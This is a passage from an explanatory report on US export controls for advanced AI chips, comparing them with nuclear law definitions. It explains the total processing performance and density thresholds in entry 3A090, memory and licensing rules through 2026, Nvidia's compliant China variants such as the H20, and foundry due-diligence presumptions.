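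Like neptunium, some isotopes of americium can sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons but fall outside the IAEA's definition of nuclear material. The agency's governing board considered both elements in 1999. It judged the risk from neptunium to be much lower than that from uranium or plutonium, and the risk from americium to be practically nil for the time being. Instead of changing the definition, it asked for voluntary reports on separated stocks and exports, partly because little separated material existed outside the countries with nuclear weapons, a situation that could change.

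Americium also complicates the claim that plutonium cannot leave the class. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. If a kilogram of plutonium from spent fuel contains 100 grams of plutonium-241, about 50 grams will have become americium after 14 years and will no longer be special nuclear material. An owner gains nothing useful from this, since the other isotopes remain.

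### A fixed scale with chosen marks

These choices make it hard to argue that physics alone determines the definitions in nuclear law, but physics does provide the scale. Uranium enriched to 15% today has the same isotopic proportions and nuclear properties as uranium enriched to 15% in 1954, and it needs just as much further enrichment to reach 90%. If the NRC moved the line to 12%, an owner could reclassify the uranium in a warehouse from existing records, without any new kind of measurement. No supplier could respond by producing 15% uranium that behaved like 90% uranium.

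The risk at a given enrichment level can still change. Kemp and colleagues observe that the software and information needed to design weapons have spread, which makes control of the material itself more important. Better enrichment technology would also shorten the time needed to go from 15% to 90%. These are good reasons to reconsider a threshold, but they concern what the holder of the uranium can do. Because the uranium itself has not changed, an argument from 1954 about a 10% limit is still intelligible, and partly usable, seventy years later.

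### When the law controls machines

Nuclear law also covers equipment, for which the definitions are much less clear-cut. In the 1954 Act, the U.S. Congress defined an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose "principal purpose" is to serve as a weapon or to help develop one. This definition depends on the device's purpose, whereas material counts as plutonium whatever its owner intends. For the plants that make special nuclear material, the Act has the Commission determine by rule which equipment can produce it in quantities that matter for national security.

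Export controls on parts face the same difficulty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 restricts exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing fissile material, but doesn't define the phrase. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls, maintains lists of the items the phrase covers, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar list for US exporters. Many entries combine a purpose with a technical parameter.

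The Nuclear Suppliers Group's control lists include the power supplies that drive centrifuge motors. An older edition described them as having outputs between 600 and 2,000 hertz, among other features. The current edition covers outputs of 600 hertz and above and relaxes the stability requirement, so an exporter needs to know which edition applies as well as what the product can do. A general review of the group's lists, finished in 2013, produced 54 amendments. The statutory definition of special nuclear material, by comparison, has hardly changed since 1954.

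Testing can settle whether a sample is plutonium, but even a close physical examination may not settle what a part is for. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. American officials obtained some of them and could measure their diameter, alloy and strength. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought that artillery rockets were more likely. The team that searched Iraq after the invasion favoured the rocket explanation.

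The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used both approaches. For enriched uranium, it relied mainly on two numbers. Iran could keep 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas, or the equivalent in other forms, enriched to no more than 3.67%. That much of the compound contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. At the Natanz plant, the agreement allowed 5,060 centrifuges and had to specify the model, the IR-1, because centrifuges differ so much in capacity. Engineers rate them in separative work units, a measure of how much sorting of isotopes a machine does. An IR-1 produces roughly one unit a year, and a large American design produces several hundred.

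### Is a chip more like uranium or a centrifuge?

Sastry and colleagues compare computing power to uranium. Like uranium, chips are small, portable and valuable, a few countries dominate their supply, and a serious user needs a lot of them. A government could conceivably track them by counting them in and out of a warehouse.

A chip, however, works more like a centrifuge. Both work at a certain rate, so their total output depends on how long they run. Half as many centrifuges can produce the same amount of enriched uranium in twice the time, whereas no amount of time makes up for having only half the uranium a bomb needs. Roughly the same is true of chips as of centrifuges, since a smaller group can often complete the same training job by running for longer. Operators link both kinds of machine together to do what no single one could, and engineers keep improving both, so a count of machines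 is informative only together with a rating for each, such as total processing performance for chips.

The comparison also makes chip control look less strange, because export rules for machinery normally need regular amendment. Governments have regulated enrichment equipment for half a century with parameters, lists and arguments about purpose, and they have kept revising the lists rather than abandoning them.

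A chip is nevertheless harder to define than a centrifuge in two respects. First, uranium centrifuges have few other uses, so "especially designed" identifies most of them well enough. A processor that trains AI models may also simulate weather or render films, and its maker may have designed it for all of these. Second, their outputs differ. An inspector can measure the enrichment of a centrifuge plant's uranium, and the separative work needed to reach 90% from a given starting point follows from fixed physical quantities. An AI model is a computer file that its owner can copy in minutes, and no physical constant determines how much computing someone needs to produce a model of a given ability.

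## How US export rules define an AI chip

No physical constant defines an AI chip, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to choose which properties to count. It listed them in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, its catalogue of regulated goods. BIS introduced the entry in October 2022 and has since rewritten and added to it. Most of the entry concerns arithmetic speed and silicon area. It applies whether or not anyone runs AI models on a chip, so it covers a processor for weather simulation on much the same terms. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS calls these chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence", but the new name didn't change which chips are covered.

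### The 2022 version

The first version covered only chips that met two conditions. A chip's links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions and excluding connections to ordinary working memory. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to reach 4,800. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, has main links that carry 600 gigabytes per second and scores 4,992 on the second measure, so BIS probably chose the thresholds with it in mind.

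The link-speed condition was a proxy for the ability to join many chips into one large machine. It also let makers avoid the rule easily, because a chip with slow enough links fell outside the definition however fast it computed. BIS dropped the condition a year later.

The score was awkward to calculate because BIS had divided processing units into three types, with a separate paragraph for each and a fourth for combinations. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). BIS disagreed, but it rewrote the entry to simplify the calculation after what it described as extensive work with its technical advisory committees.

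### Total processing performance

Since October 2023 the entry has used a single formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure on the maker's data sheet. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds their scores.

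Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 156 trillion steps:

2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

On 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, and the score is the same:

2 × 312 × 8 = 4,992

Multiplying by bit length cancels out the speed gained from using shorter numbers, but not always exactly, so the exporter must use whichever format gives the highest score. The A100's score is therefore 4,992, even though it scores only 1,248 on 64-bit numbers. BIS doesn't count the extra speed that some chips reach when many entries in a matrix are zero. Counting it would have doubled the A100's score to 9,984.

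The choice of format matters more for newer chips. Nvidia lists a peak speed for its B300, from the Blackwell Ultra generation, of about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and about 5,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Because halving the bit length triples the speed, the chip's TPP is 60,000 at 4 bits but 40,000 at 8 bits. The official score is therefore 50 percent higher than the 8-bit figure because of a format that developers have used mainly for running models, not for training them.

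### Performance density

The second quantity in the 2023 version is a ratio:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area

The applicable area is measured in square millimetres and includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. Chipmakers adopted these transistors at roughly the 16-nanometre generation. Counting only these dies stops a company from lowering a chip's density by packaging an advanced die with a large, cheap one from an older process. A chip with only flat transistors has an applicable area of zero, so the ratio is undefined, but the entry still covers the chip if its TPP reaches 4,800.

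Density reflects the quality of the manufacturing process, but it also addresses a weakness of any limit on single chips: a buyer can order several smaller ones instead. Suppose a maker sells a 270-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 1,700. Three of them would have a combined TPP slightly above an A100's, although each is far below 4,800. Each has a density of 6.3, which is high enough for the entry to cover it if it is for data centres.

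The entry combines the two quantities in two paragraphs. Paragraph 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers weaker or less dense chips in two overlapping bands. The first band covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92. The second covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92. The result for a data-centre chip is as follows.

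| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Outside | Outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

The density figure of 5.92 looks less arbitrary when compared with the A100. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a density of 5.92 would have an area of 811 square millimetres, close to the A100's 826 and to the largest die that current equipment can print.

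Exporters of 3A090.b chips can often use a licence exception that is not available for data-centre chips in 3A090.a. To use it for China, they must notify BIS beforehand and wait to hear whether they need a licence after all. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls the 3A090.b band a "gray zone".

The controls still apply when a chip is built into another product. A related entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain these chips. Some products are classified under other entries because of a different feature, such as encryption. In 2023, BIS added paragraphs marked ".z" to nine entries to identify products that also meet the chip thresholds.

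The November 2026 rule appears not to have changed the TPP and density thresholds. BIS's summary lists new controls on remote access, new licence requirements for five countries, changes for chip manufacturers and the repeal of an older framework, but no new threshold for a single chip. The rule does amend the part of the regulations that contains 3A090, but the National Law Review connects that amendment to a presumption about chips from certain designers, not to the thresholds.

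### Six chips on the scale

The table applies the formulas to six Nvidia products, using the company's published speeds without the speedup from skipping zeros. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card, and the other five are data-centre chips.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second × bits | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 3A090.a, 4% above 4,800 |
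| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a, 3.3 times 4,800 |
| H200 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a, 3.3 times 4,800 |
| B300 | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | About 1,600 | About 37.5 | 3A090.a, 12.5 times 4,800 |
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 × 16 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, 10% above 4,800 |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside, 1.3% below 2,400 |

Two of the die areas are estimates. The B300 has two dies, each near the maximum printable size, and the H20's figure assumes it uses the same die as the H100. A small error in either estimate would not change the result.

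The first five chips all have a TPP above 4,800, so their density doesn't affect their classification. Density matters for the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. The H20's density is above 1.6, so the chip would fall under 3A090.b if its TPP were 32 points higher. It would also fall under that paragraph if its density were 3.2, about 10% above the actual figure.

TPP measures how fast a chip could do arithmetic if the data always arrived in time. It leaves out memory bandwidth, links to other chips, software and power consumption. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, although the H200 has better memory. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, could therefore treat them as interchangeable when converting the new rule's limit of 12 million TPP into about 750 "H100 or H200" chips.

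The H20 falls outside the definition, but it can answer a single user faster than the H100, which exceeds the main threshold more than three times over. Memory bandwidth sets the limit when a chip serves one user. With a 50-gigabyte model, the H100's 3,350 gigabytes per second allow at most 67 words per second, the H20's 4,000 allow 80 and the H200's 4,800 allow 96. The H100 regains its advantage over the H20 when it serves many users at once, because each reading of the model then supports far more arithmetic, and it is much better for training.

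### Memory as a controlled item

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added paragraph 3A090.c in December 2024, which covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold as a separate component. HBM is made of stacked memory dies and sits close to the processor. Chinese companies that design their own AI processors also need it.

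The measure is again a ratio, bandwidth divided by the area of the package or stack, and the paragraph applies above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack delivers up to 819 gigabytes per second, so one with a package of 120 square millimetres would reach up to 6.8, more than three times the limit.

The paragraph doesn't cover memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. The H20's memory therefore doesn't bring the chip under the entry, but Nvidia would need a licence to ship the same memory stacks separately.

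### Designed or marketed for data centres

A note to 3A090 exempts chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. Above that figure, the entry also covers gaming chips such as the RTX 4090, but their exporters can use a notification procedure that is not available for data-centre chips in 3A090.a.

Two chips with similar measurements can be classified differently because they are sold for different uses. Nvidia makes both the L4, a small data-centre card, and the RTX 4070, a gaming card, from the same die design, which has an area of about 295 square millimetres. By Nvidia's figures, the L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6, and the RTX 4070 has a TPP of 1,864 and a density of 6.3. Both meet the numerical conditions for 3A090.a, but only the L4 is in the class, because Nvidia sells it for data centres and the RTX 4070 for gaming.

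Data-centre and gaming cards differ in design as well as in label. A data-centre card usually relies on the server's fans, suits continuous use and fits closely beside others, while a gaming card has large fans of its own and outputs for a monitor. In 2017 Nvidia also barred most data-centre use in the software licence for its gaming cards. The designs and the licence are evidence of what the company intends, but they don't prevent a buyer from putting gaming cards in a rack and training a model on them.

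Because of the word "or", a chip designed for games enters the class if someone markets it for data centres, so a sales brochure can change its legal status. The note doesn't specify whose marketing counts. If a reseller advertises gaming cards to cloud companies, the maker can argue that it never marketed them that way, and BIS can reply that the reseller's marketing counts. Nuclear export law has a similar problem with parts "especially designed" for enrichment plants.

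BIS created the exemption because the density condition would otherwise cover millions of ordinary graphics cards, including ones that no company would choose for a large AI model. The 4,800 ceiling limits how much a maker can gain by calling a chip a gaming product.

### What a factory has to presume

A foundry, the factory that makes dies to other companies' designs, has even less information. It may not know what the finished chip will be, since another company often packages the dies, and a customer might lie. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that they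 must also presume that the chips are designed or marketed for data centres. These companies therefore don't have to guess at anyone's intentions unless they want to rebut the presumption.

One way to rebut the presumption is to show that BIS has approved the designer or that the designer meets the rule's conditions for authorization. Another is for the foundry or an approved packaging company to vouch for the finished chip, mainly by its transistor count. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* gives the limits as 30 billion transistors, 35 billion for exports completed in 2027, and 40 billion from 2029. The higher limits apply only to chips without high-bandwidth memory.

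A transistor count is a cruder measure than TPP, but a foundry can estimate it from the die without knowing how fast the product will run. The two measures can also lead to different classifications. The die in the RTX 4070 has nearly 36 billion transistors, so it would exceed the basic limit even though the finished gaming card is outside 3A090.

According to the National Law Review, the November 2026 rule removed two ways of rebutting the presumption for designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent company is based, in China, a number of other countries of concern, or the five countries that now need licences. These designers generally need approval or authorization themselves. How a factory must treat their chips depends more on who designed them than on the chips' measurements.

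### The second set of lines

In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review for chips bound for China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. (DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory, and HBM is one form of it.) The H200 qualifies, but it remains in 3A090.a, so every shipment still needs a licence.

The rule in the Federal Register (2026) names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD rates the MI325X at 1,307.4 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 20,918.

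| Chip | TPP | Distance from 21,000 | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Distance from 6,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,824 | 25% below | 4,800 | 26% below |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 0.4% below | 6,000 | 8% below |
| B300 | 60,000 | 186% above | 8,000 | 23% above |

The TPP limit is so close to the MI325X's TPP that BIS almost certainly chose it with that chip in mind. The H200 is well below both limits. If BIS had wanted to admit only the H200 and weaker chips, it could have set the TPP limit at 16,000.

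A presidential proclamation, also from January 2026, uses the same two quantities to define which advanced chips face a 25% import tariff, with exemptions for many American uses. It covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a DRAM bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000, which include the H200, and chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200, which include the MI325X. Each pair of ranges is set narrowly around one product, whereas the licensing rule sets only upper limits. An H100 is below both licensing limits, but its bandwidth of 3,350 is too low for the tariff to apply.

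Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), these exports remain eligible for case-by-case review even if they also fall under the separate controls on supercomputers and advanced chip production. An H200 sent to China from a third country, or to a Chinese company's data centre abroad, still faces a presumption of denial.

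To prevent omissions, BIS defined total DRAM bandwidth to include all the memory a chip uses, inside or outside the package, except memory it reaches over a link whose bandwidth already counts as interconnect. Applicants must report interconnect bandwidth, but the rule doesn't limit it. A chip with 6,400 gigabytes per second from its own memory and another 1,000 from memory across an interconnect would therefore stay below the 6,500 threshold. Remote memory is usually slower to respond, so it can't fully replace the chip's own memory.

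The summary of the rule restricts the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. That condition would have stopped a company from designing a new chip just below the limits solely for China. The amended regulations don't repeat it, but they have a similar effect because the 50% limit on shipments to China and Macau allows no shipments of a chip with no American sales.

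### Who checks the figures

The exporter determines whether a chip falls under 3A090, and can ask BIS for a ruling if in doubt. The formula uses a theoretical peak, and the entry requires the exporter to use the highest value the maker claims for the chip. In ordinary markets, customers want fast chips, which discourages makers from understating speeds. But when a chip is sold mainly to a country under export controls, a low official figure helps sell it.

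The January rule requires applicants who want case-by-case review to give BIS five figures: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the memory in the package, and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. They must also explain any change in the specifications since the chip's launch. Before each shipment leaves the country, an independent testing laboratory must confirm the chip's technical capabilities, including the first four figures.

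The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, must not be controlled by a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo, and may have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It must run the tests in the United States. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so this requirement also brings them through US customs, where the tariff applies. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch but must choose the sample itself. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason.

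A laboratory can measure much of this well by timing large matrix multiplications, measuring the flow of data to and from memory, and comparing power consumption with the maker's figure. The January rule specifies who may do the testing but not how. TPP is difficult to confirm because it is a theoretical maximum that real programs don't reach. The declaration is false if the chip runs faster than its declared peak, but a slower result is expected and doesn't show whether software is holding back a faster chip. To rule that out, the laboratory would have to examine the design or find out whether the maker had permanently disabled the inactive units.

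The testing requirement covers only chips whose exporters seek case-by-case review under the January policy. A maker can declare a chip to be just below the 3A090 thresholds without a laboratory certificate, as Nvidia could with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368.

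## Chips redesigned to fall outside the definition

Nvidia's H20 is a compliant variant, a chip that its maker has altered so that its rated figures fall outside a control threshold and it can be sold lawfully. Such chips are possible because an export rule measures only one or two attributes of a chip, while the chip's usefulness depends on several, including arithmetic speed, memory and links to other chips. A maker can reduce a measured attribute and leave the others unchanged.

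How much the customer loses depends on how heavily the work relies on the attribute that the maker cut. If a program spends a share s of its time on one activity, and the maker slows that activity by a factor of r, then

new running time = (1 − s) + s × r

where the old running time is 1. Suppose a program spends a tenth of its time moving data between chips. Halving the speed of the links makes it take 1.1 times as long, so a 50% cut in the measured figure costs the customer only about 9% of the chip's output. If the program spent nine-tenths of its time moving data, the same cut would cost almost half.

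Reducing a chip's performance is also cheap, because the maker can disable part of an existing die instead of designing a new one. The table lists Nvidia's main variants for China, with total processing performance (TPP) calculated from the company's published speeds.

| Variant | Based on | What Nvidia cut | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | A100 | Links, from 600 to 400 GB/s | TPP of 4,992 |
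| H800 (2023) | H100 | Links, from 900 to 400 GB/s | TPP of 15,824 |
| RTX 4090 D (2023) | RTX 4090 | TPP, from 5,285 to 4,708 | 24 GB of memory at full speed |
| H20 (2024) | H100 | TPP, from 15,824 to 2,368 | Links of 900 GB/s, with faster memory than the H100 |
| RTX 5090 D (2025) | RTX 5090 | TPP, from 6,704 to 4,750 | 32 GB of memory at full speed |
| RTX 5090 D V2 (2025) | RTX 5090 D | Memory bandwidth, from 1,792 to 1,344 GB/s, and a quarter of the memory | TPP of 4,750 |

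### Slower links

The first US rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it had both a high arithmetic score and fast links to other chips. About a month later, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the A100's full arithmetic speed but links below the threshold. The H800, a similarly modified version of the H100, followed in 2023. Nvidia also removed nearly all of the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which physical simulations need but AI work hardly uses.

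The slower links connect chips inside a server, so they would not slow a model that runs on a single chip. If a training job spent 20% of its time on the original chips waiting for these links, it would take 1.1 times as long on A800s as on A100s, and 1.25 times as long on H800s as on H100s. Five H800s would then do the work of four H100s.

Programmers can reduce the loss by having the chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model, one of the strongest openly available models of 2024, on 2,048 H800s. It reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days with all the chips running, and assigning 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to data traffic. Those units were unavailable for calculation, a real drawback but one that a capable engineering team could manage.

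### What the regulator changed in 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in October 2023 that chips outside its rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. BIS then removed the parameter that Nvidia had designed its China chips around, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes. Those chips, the A800 and H800, both had a TPP above 4,800, so they now needed licences. The new rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but the government told Nvidia in October to apply it to its data-centre chips immediately.

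In one passage of the 2023 rule, BIS misleadingly told a commenter that it was keeping the link-speed parameter. The revised text of 3A090, the entry that defines controlled chips, doesn't contain the parameter, and BIS wrote in its summary that it had removed it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security added a performance density threshold to prevent what it called the workaround of buying "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". In its summary, the bureau also describes the threshold as a way to pre-empt future workarounds. A maker can lower a chip's density only by spreading the arithmetic over more silicon, which is expensive.

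Exporters can use the notification procedure for China to ship data-centre chips in the 3A090.b band and the strongest gaming cards. BIS considered the 3A090.b chips less powerful but still usable for large-scale training by an organization with enough money. The exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment under it. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to object. If they do not, the exporter receives a confirmation number to include in the customs filing. Exporters cannot use the procedure for sales to military users.

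The notification procedure lets BIS review chips near the performance threshold without deciding in advance that all of them are dangerous. In April 2024, according to the Federal Register, BIS split the procedure in two so that exports to less sensitive destinations and transfers within China could go ahead under a separate exception without notification.

### The H20 and its memory

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, which has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, just low enough to bring its TPP below 2,400. The H20 kept the H100's fast links and has more memory, 96 gigabytes instead of 80.

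The density rule made this redesign more expensive. At the H100's density, 122 square millimetres of silicon would be enough for a TPP of 2,368, but a chip that dense would fall under the strictest paragraph of 3A090. Nvidia therefore had to use roughly seven times as much silicon as that performance required. The extra silicon had some use, because memory interfaces sit along a die's edges and a large die has more room for them.

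Nvidia planned two smaller data-centre cards alongside the H20, and both fell outside the definition. The L20 had a TPP of about 1,910, so its density had to be below 3.2, and it was 3.14. The L2's density of about 5.2 would have been too high for a more powerful chip, but the rule starts at a TPP of 1,600 and the L2's was about 1,540. Each of the three chips fell just below a different threshold, which shows how precisely a maker can design to a published formula.

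The H20 was much better at running models than one would expect from its TPP. It can answer a single user faster than an H100, but that advantage depends on how many users it serves at once. For example, a model of 50 billion numbers, stored at 8 bits each, fills 50 gigabytes. Producing a word takes about 100 billion operations for each user, while a single reading of the model from memory serves every user whose answer is in progress.

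The H20 reads the model in 12.5 milliseconds and needs about 0.34 milliseconds of arithmetic per user. The H100 takes 14.9 milliseconds to read it but needs only 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic per user. If each chip reads and calculates at the same time, the slower of the two activities determines how long a word takes:

time per word = the larger of (reading time) and (number of users × arithmetic time per user)

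The H20 is at least as fast as the H100 with up to about 44 simultaneous users. With 300 users, it takes about 101 milliseconds per word, compared with 15 for the H100. The calculation leaves out the record of each conversation, which a chip must also read from memory, so long conversations favour the H20 further.

Training is different because it keeps the arithmetic units busy. A buyer would need 6.7 H20s to match the peak arithmetic speed of one H100, and at their rated power those H20s would use 3.8 times as much electricity. A large company could still train a model on H20s, but it would need many more chips, buildings and power connections.

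### Gaming cards for China

Nvidia's RTX 4090 had a total processing performance (TPP) 10% above the 4,800 limit for exempt gaming cards. The company could have used the notification procedure, but it instead made the RTX 4090 D, which had fewer active processing units and a TPP 2% below the limit. The next-generation RTX 5090 D was 1% below it. Its TPP was 29% lower than the RTX 5090's, but its memory was unchanged.

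These gaming cards can run small and medium-sized models, and train or adapt small ones. They are harder to combine because Nvidia had already removed the special links that connected earlier generations of gaming cards. Workshops in China have rebuilt some RTX 4090s with twice the memory and with fans suited to a server, which makes the distinction between gaming and data-centre products less clear.

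BIS accepted this risk to avoid controlling ordinary computer equipment. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think an international agreement could make a similar exception. They acknowledge that leading gaming cards are not dramatically weaker for AI than data-centre chips and may be better value. But they argue that major companies have legal and practical reasons not to use them at scale, and that intelligence agencies or inspectors would probably notice if one company collected enough of them to matter. This argument is stronger for training a leading model, which takes thousands of cards, than for running a model that has already been released.

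### The licence letters of April 2025

BIS eventually controlled the H20 without changing the definition in 3A090. It can require a licence for a particular product by sending the company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that the government now required a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government's stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308.

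Nvidia's disclosure did not give numerical limits, but Intel reportedly gave them to its Chinese customers. A chip needed a licence if it reached any of three figures:

| Quantity | Reported limit (GB/s) | H20 (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| Interconnect and other input/output | 1,100 | About 900 from its main links |
| The two together | 1,700 | About 4,900 |

The H20's memory bandwidth was almost three times the limit, because Nvidia had cut the chip's processing performance to meet the 2023 thresholds but kept its memory bandwidth. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments, and AMD expected a charge of up to $800 million.

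Nvidia then designed products to fit the new limits. The RTX 5090 D V2, released in China in August 2025, has a memory bandwidth 4% below the limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second. Reuters reported that month that the RTX 6000D, a workstation card for China, would have a bandwidth of 1,398, or 0.1% below the limit. Demand for that card was reportedly weak. By then a product could be sold freely only if both its arithmetic performance and its memory bandwidth were reduced, which gave customers less reason to buy it.

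US policy on the H20 changed again in July 2025, when Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. Meanwhile, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October.

In December the President announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security implemented the decision in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. In nine months, officials had moved from restricting a weak chip outside the definition to considering licences for a strong one inside it, without changing the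 thresholds in 3A090.

### Moving the test to the factory

Anyone could look up the figures that showed Nvidia's variants complied. A less scrupulous designer could falsely tell a foundry that a chip was below the thresholds. In October 2024 TSMC, the world's largest foundry, stopped shipments to the Chinese designer Sophgo, reportedly because a die it had made for Sophgo matched one in an AI processor from Huawei, which was under US restrictions. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

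In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave foundries a warning sign to look for. If a product had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the foundry was supposed to investigate before going ahead. But chips with fewer transistors can also reach the 3A090 thresholds, and BIS described several other weaknesses in its rule of January 2025. A foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and the file does not always reveal how fast the chip will be. A customer can also order a modest die and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

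The 2025 rule therefore presumes that a logic chip belongs in 3A090.a if it is made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or below or has non-planar transistors. A foundry can rebut this presumption with its own transistor count only if it packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule does not restrict where approved packaging companies, which BIS has vetted, package chips.

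BIS initially approved 24 packaging companies and 33 chip designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. The approved designers' chips are exempt from the presumption. Other designers could at first be authorized if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain other countries, mostly allies, had no parent company in an embargoed country, and agreed to supply information. Foundries report these designers' purchases to BIS each quarter and complete a questionnaire meant to reveal signs of a front company.

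For the transistor limit, BIS uses an estimate:

approximate transistor count = transistors per mm² that the process can make × die area in mm²

A foundry knows both the transistor density and the die area of the chips it makes. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, typical of a 7-nanometre process, the basic limit of 30 billion transistors corresponds to a die of about 333 square millimetres. At a typical 16-nanometre density of about 29 million, that many transistors would need more than 1,000 square millimetres, larger than any single die current equipment can print.

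The count cannot separate AI chips from other processors very well. Apple's M3 Pro, a laptop processor, has 37 billion transistors. The limit may also be too generous to specialized AI chips. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,824, so a chip with the same ratio and just under 30 billion transistors would score

15,824 × 30 / 80 = 5,934

which is well above 4,800. BIS considers it very unlikely that a chip below the limit is an advanced AI chip, but this estimate suggests that one is possible. The attestation removes only the presumption. A chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds remains controlled, although the foundry might not discover that it does.

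The November 2026 rule stopped foundries and packaging companies from relying on a transistor count for many designers, including those in China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to the National Law Review, the rule also requires a licence when a foundry or packaging company ships a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized.

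Authorization is becoming harder for designers to rely on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved a deadline from April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer in an eligible country is authorized only if it has applied for full approval, and the authorization lasts only 180 days. BIS expected the extension to add 20 approved designers.

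These changes make redesign less useful to a company that BIS does not trust. Removing transistors from an advanced chip does not help a Chinese designer if the foundry has to treat the chip as controlled whatever its transistor count. The rule does not restrict Nvidia in the same way, because Nvidia is an approved designer and a foundry can accept its figures. The rule mainly addresses false declarations rather than redesigns such as the A800 and H20.

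### The industry's objections

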